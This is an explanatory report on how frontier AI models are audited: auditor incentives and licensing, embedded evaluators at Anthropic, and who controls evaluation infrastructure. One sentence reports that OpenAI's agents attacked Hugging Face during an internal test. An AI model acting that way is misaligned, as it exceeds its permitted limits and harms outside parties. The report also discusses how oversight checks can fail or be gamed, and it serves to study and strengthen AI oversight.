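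Customers sometimes correct this kind of problem. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they don't want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers will be as demanding, since many of the people an AI disaster would harm are not the developer's customers.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, shares part of this worry. He told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors could come to depend on the big developers for income and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes licensing auditors, so that those who fail to enforce the standards can lose their licenses. An earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would also let private auditors impose serious penalties on developers.

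The threat of losing a license deters auditors from being lenient only if they are likely enough to get caught. Suppose leniency toward a developer earns an auditor an extra $1 million a year, and losing its license would cost it $10 million. The threat works only if the chance of getting caught is more than 10% a year. If only a disaster with a 1% annual chance would expose the auditor, the expected penalty is $100,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million it gains.

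Public bodies oversee the private auditors of radio devices, and a similar agency for AI could raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor. It could repeat a random sample of audits, or plant flaws in test models to see whether auditors find them, as researchers have done with AI auditors. In this example, the agency would have to catch a lenient auditor more than one year in ten. But it would need its own experts and the same access as the auditors, and METR can't find enough staff.

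Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around for lenient ones. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that Fathom hopes will make auditors better at measuring safety. But a public body could give more work to auditors with a good record of finding planted flaws, so that they compete to be thorough instead of lenient. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. If there are only three or four, and some may already have ties to the developer, there are few to choose from.

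Scholl's argument applies more to companies that depend on fees than to METR, which doesn't lose income when a developer dislikes its report. A developer can still punish METR by refusing access next time, and METR's investigators have admitted that this possibility influenced their report on OpenAI. Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on what happens to an auditor after an unfavorable report, as well as on who pays for the audit.

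### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work at the developer's offices with much of the access its own staff have. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The article compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks.

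Anthropic is also setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the rules at each level.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest, only METR so far | Close to an employee's | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information |

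At the highest level, Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may say what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This is a big improvement on the terms of the November assessment, which METR carried out under a separate agreement. Under the new rules, Anthropic would probably have had to allow much more of the evidence to be published.

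Supporters argue that embedded evaluators learn about problems early enough to act on them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. An evaluator who arrives just before release would be too late to prevent such an incident. Embedded evaluators can also ask questions as they arise, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

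Critics worry that the developer still controls the relationship. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Evaluators have little bargaining power without such rules and face possible conflicts of interest, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) think developers are promoting their safety measures partly to set the terms of their oversight and to attract investors.

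Events at OpenAI show how fragile outside evaluators' access to staff can be. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to embedding outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator are likely to say less, which limits what the evaluator gains from working in the company's offices.

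Who pays the evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares or taking its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, so the rule against taking its money evidently doesn't apply to every evaluator. METR and other non-profits plan to use their own funds.

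Embedding evaluators seems worth doing as long as they can publish without permission and someone other than the lab pays them. Chiodo reasonably worries that auditors may become friends with the staff, but rotating the auditors would reduce that risk. The information that evaluators would lose by staying outside is harder to replace.

However, rotation takes a lot of people. If METR placed six people with each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, or more than 70% of its staff, before it rotated anyone or did any other work.

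### Who controls the computers and the models

An evaluator can design a test and still depend on someone else to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper examines 12 African AI evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025.

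They found three common arrangements. In "extractive collaboration", Africans contribute data, labor or tasks to a project that others control. In "dependent innovation", they lead the design but can't run or continue the test without someone else's infrastructure. In "constrained independence", they lead the design and control at least some of the infrastructure, but lack the resources to expand or continue. Projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

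Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint tests by an international network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the network's only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks. In a 2025 test of AI agents, its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that test, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

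Rich members can also have a limited role. The EU's AI Office, for example, ran tests that others had designed. A shortage of money in Africa is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the division of work.

The study sampled only twelve of the projects that left enough documents to examine, and two of the twelve didn't involve running models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a record doesn't show that Kenya couldn't have repeated the test by itself. The study is better evidence of who did what in these projects than of what each participant could have done.

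Their distinction is also useful for judging American auditors. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but free credits as only partly under its control. By this standard, METR controls its staff and donated money but only partly controls its computing. To see an unreleased model, it needs the developer's consent, which its $71 million can't buy.

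### When only a few bodies can check

The biggest practical effect of having few auditors is that they can't check everything. The section on audit prices estimated that permanent teams at six developers would need about 80 full-time experts. METR couldn't supply that many even if its entire staff did nothing else. The best auditors will probably go to the largest developers, and a smaller company with weaker safeguards may have to wait. Under the EU's voluntary code, that company could sometimes skip the outside evaluation if no qualified evaluator is available.

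The few organizations with the infrastructure to test models will also decide which dangers to test for. Kenya's researchers added tests for scams in Kiswahili because they knew such scams mattered to people there. An evaluator in California or London might never think to do so.

Because there are few auditors, the leading ones have some power over developers. A developer that broke with METR would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement, and its critics would notice. But this power depends on the reputation of one small organization. If METR made a serious mistake or let a developer's secrets leak, there might be no other auditor ready to take over.

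Disagreements between checkers are much easier to settle on a blockchain than in an AI audit that relies on confidential records. Anyone who finds a false transaction can publish it, and a stranger with a $289 Bitcoin node can confirm that it breaks the rules. An auditor who finds a problem in a developer's confidential records may be allowed to publish only the conclusion. If the developer disputes it, outsiders have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.
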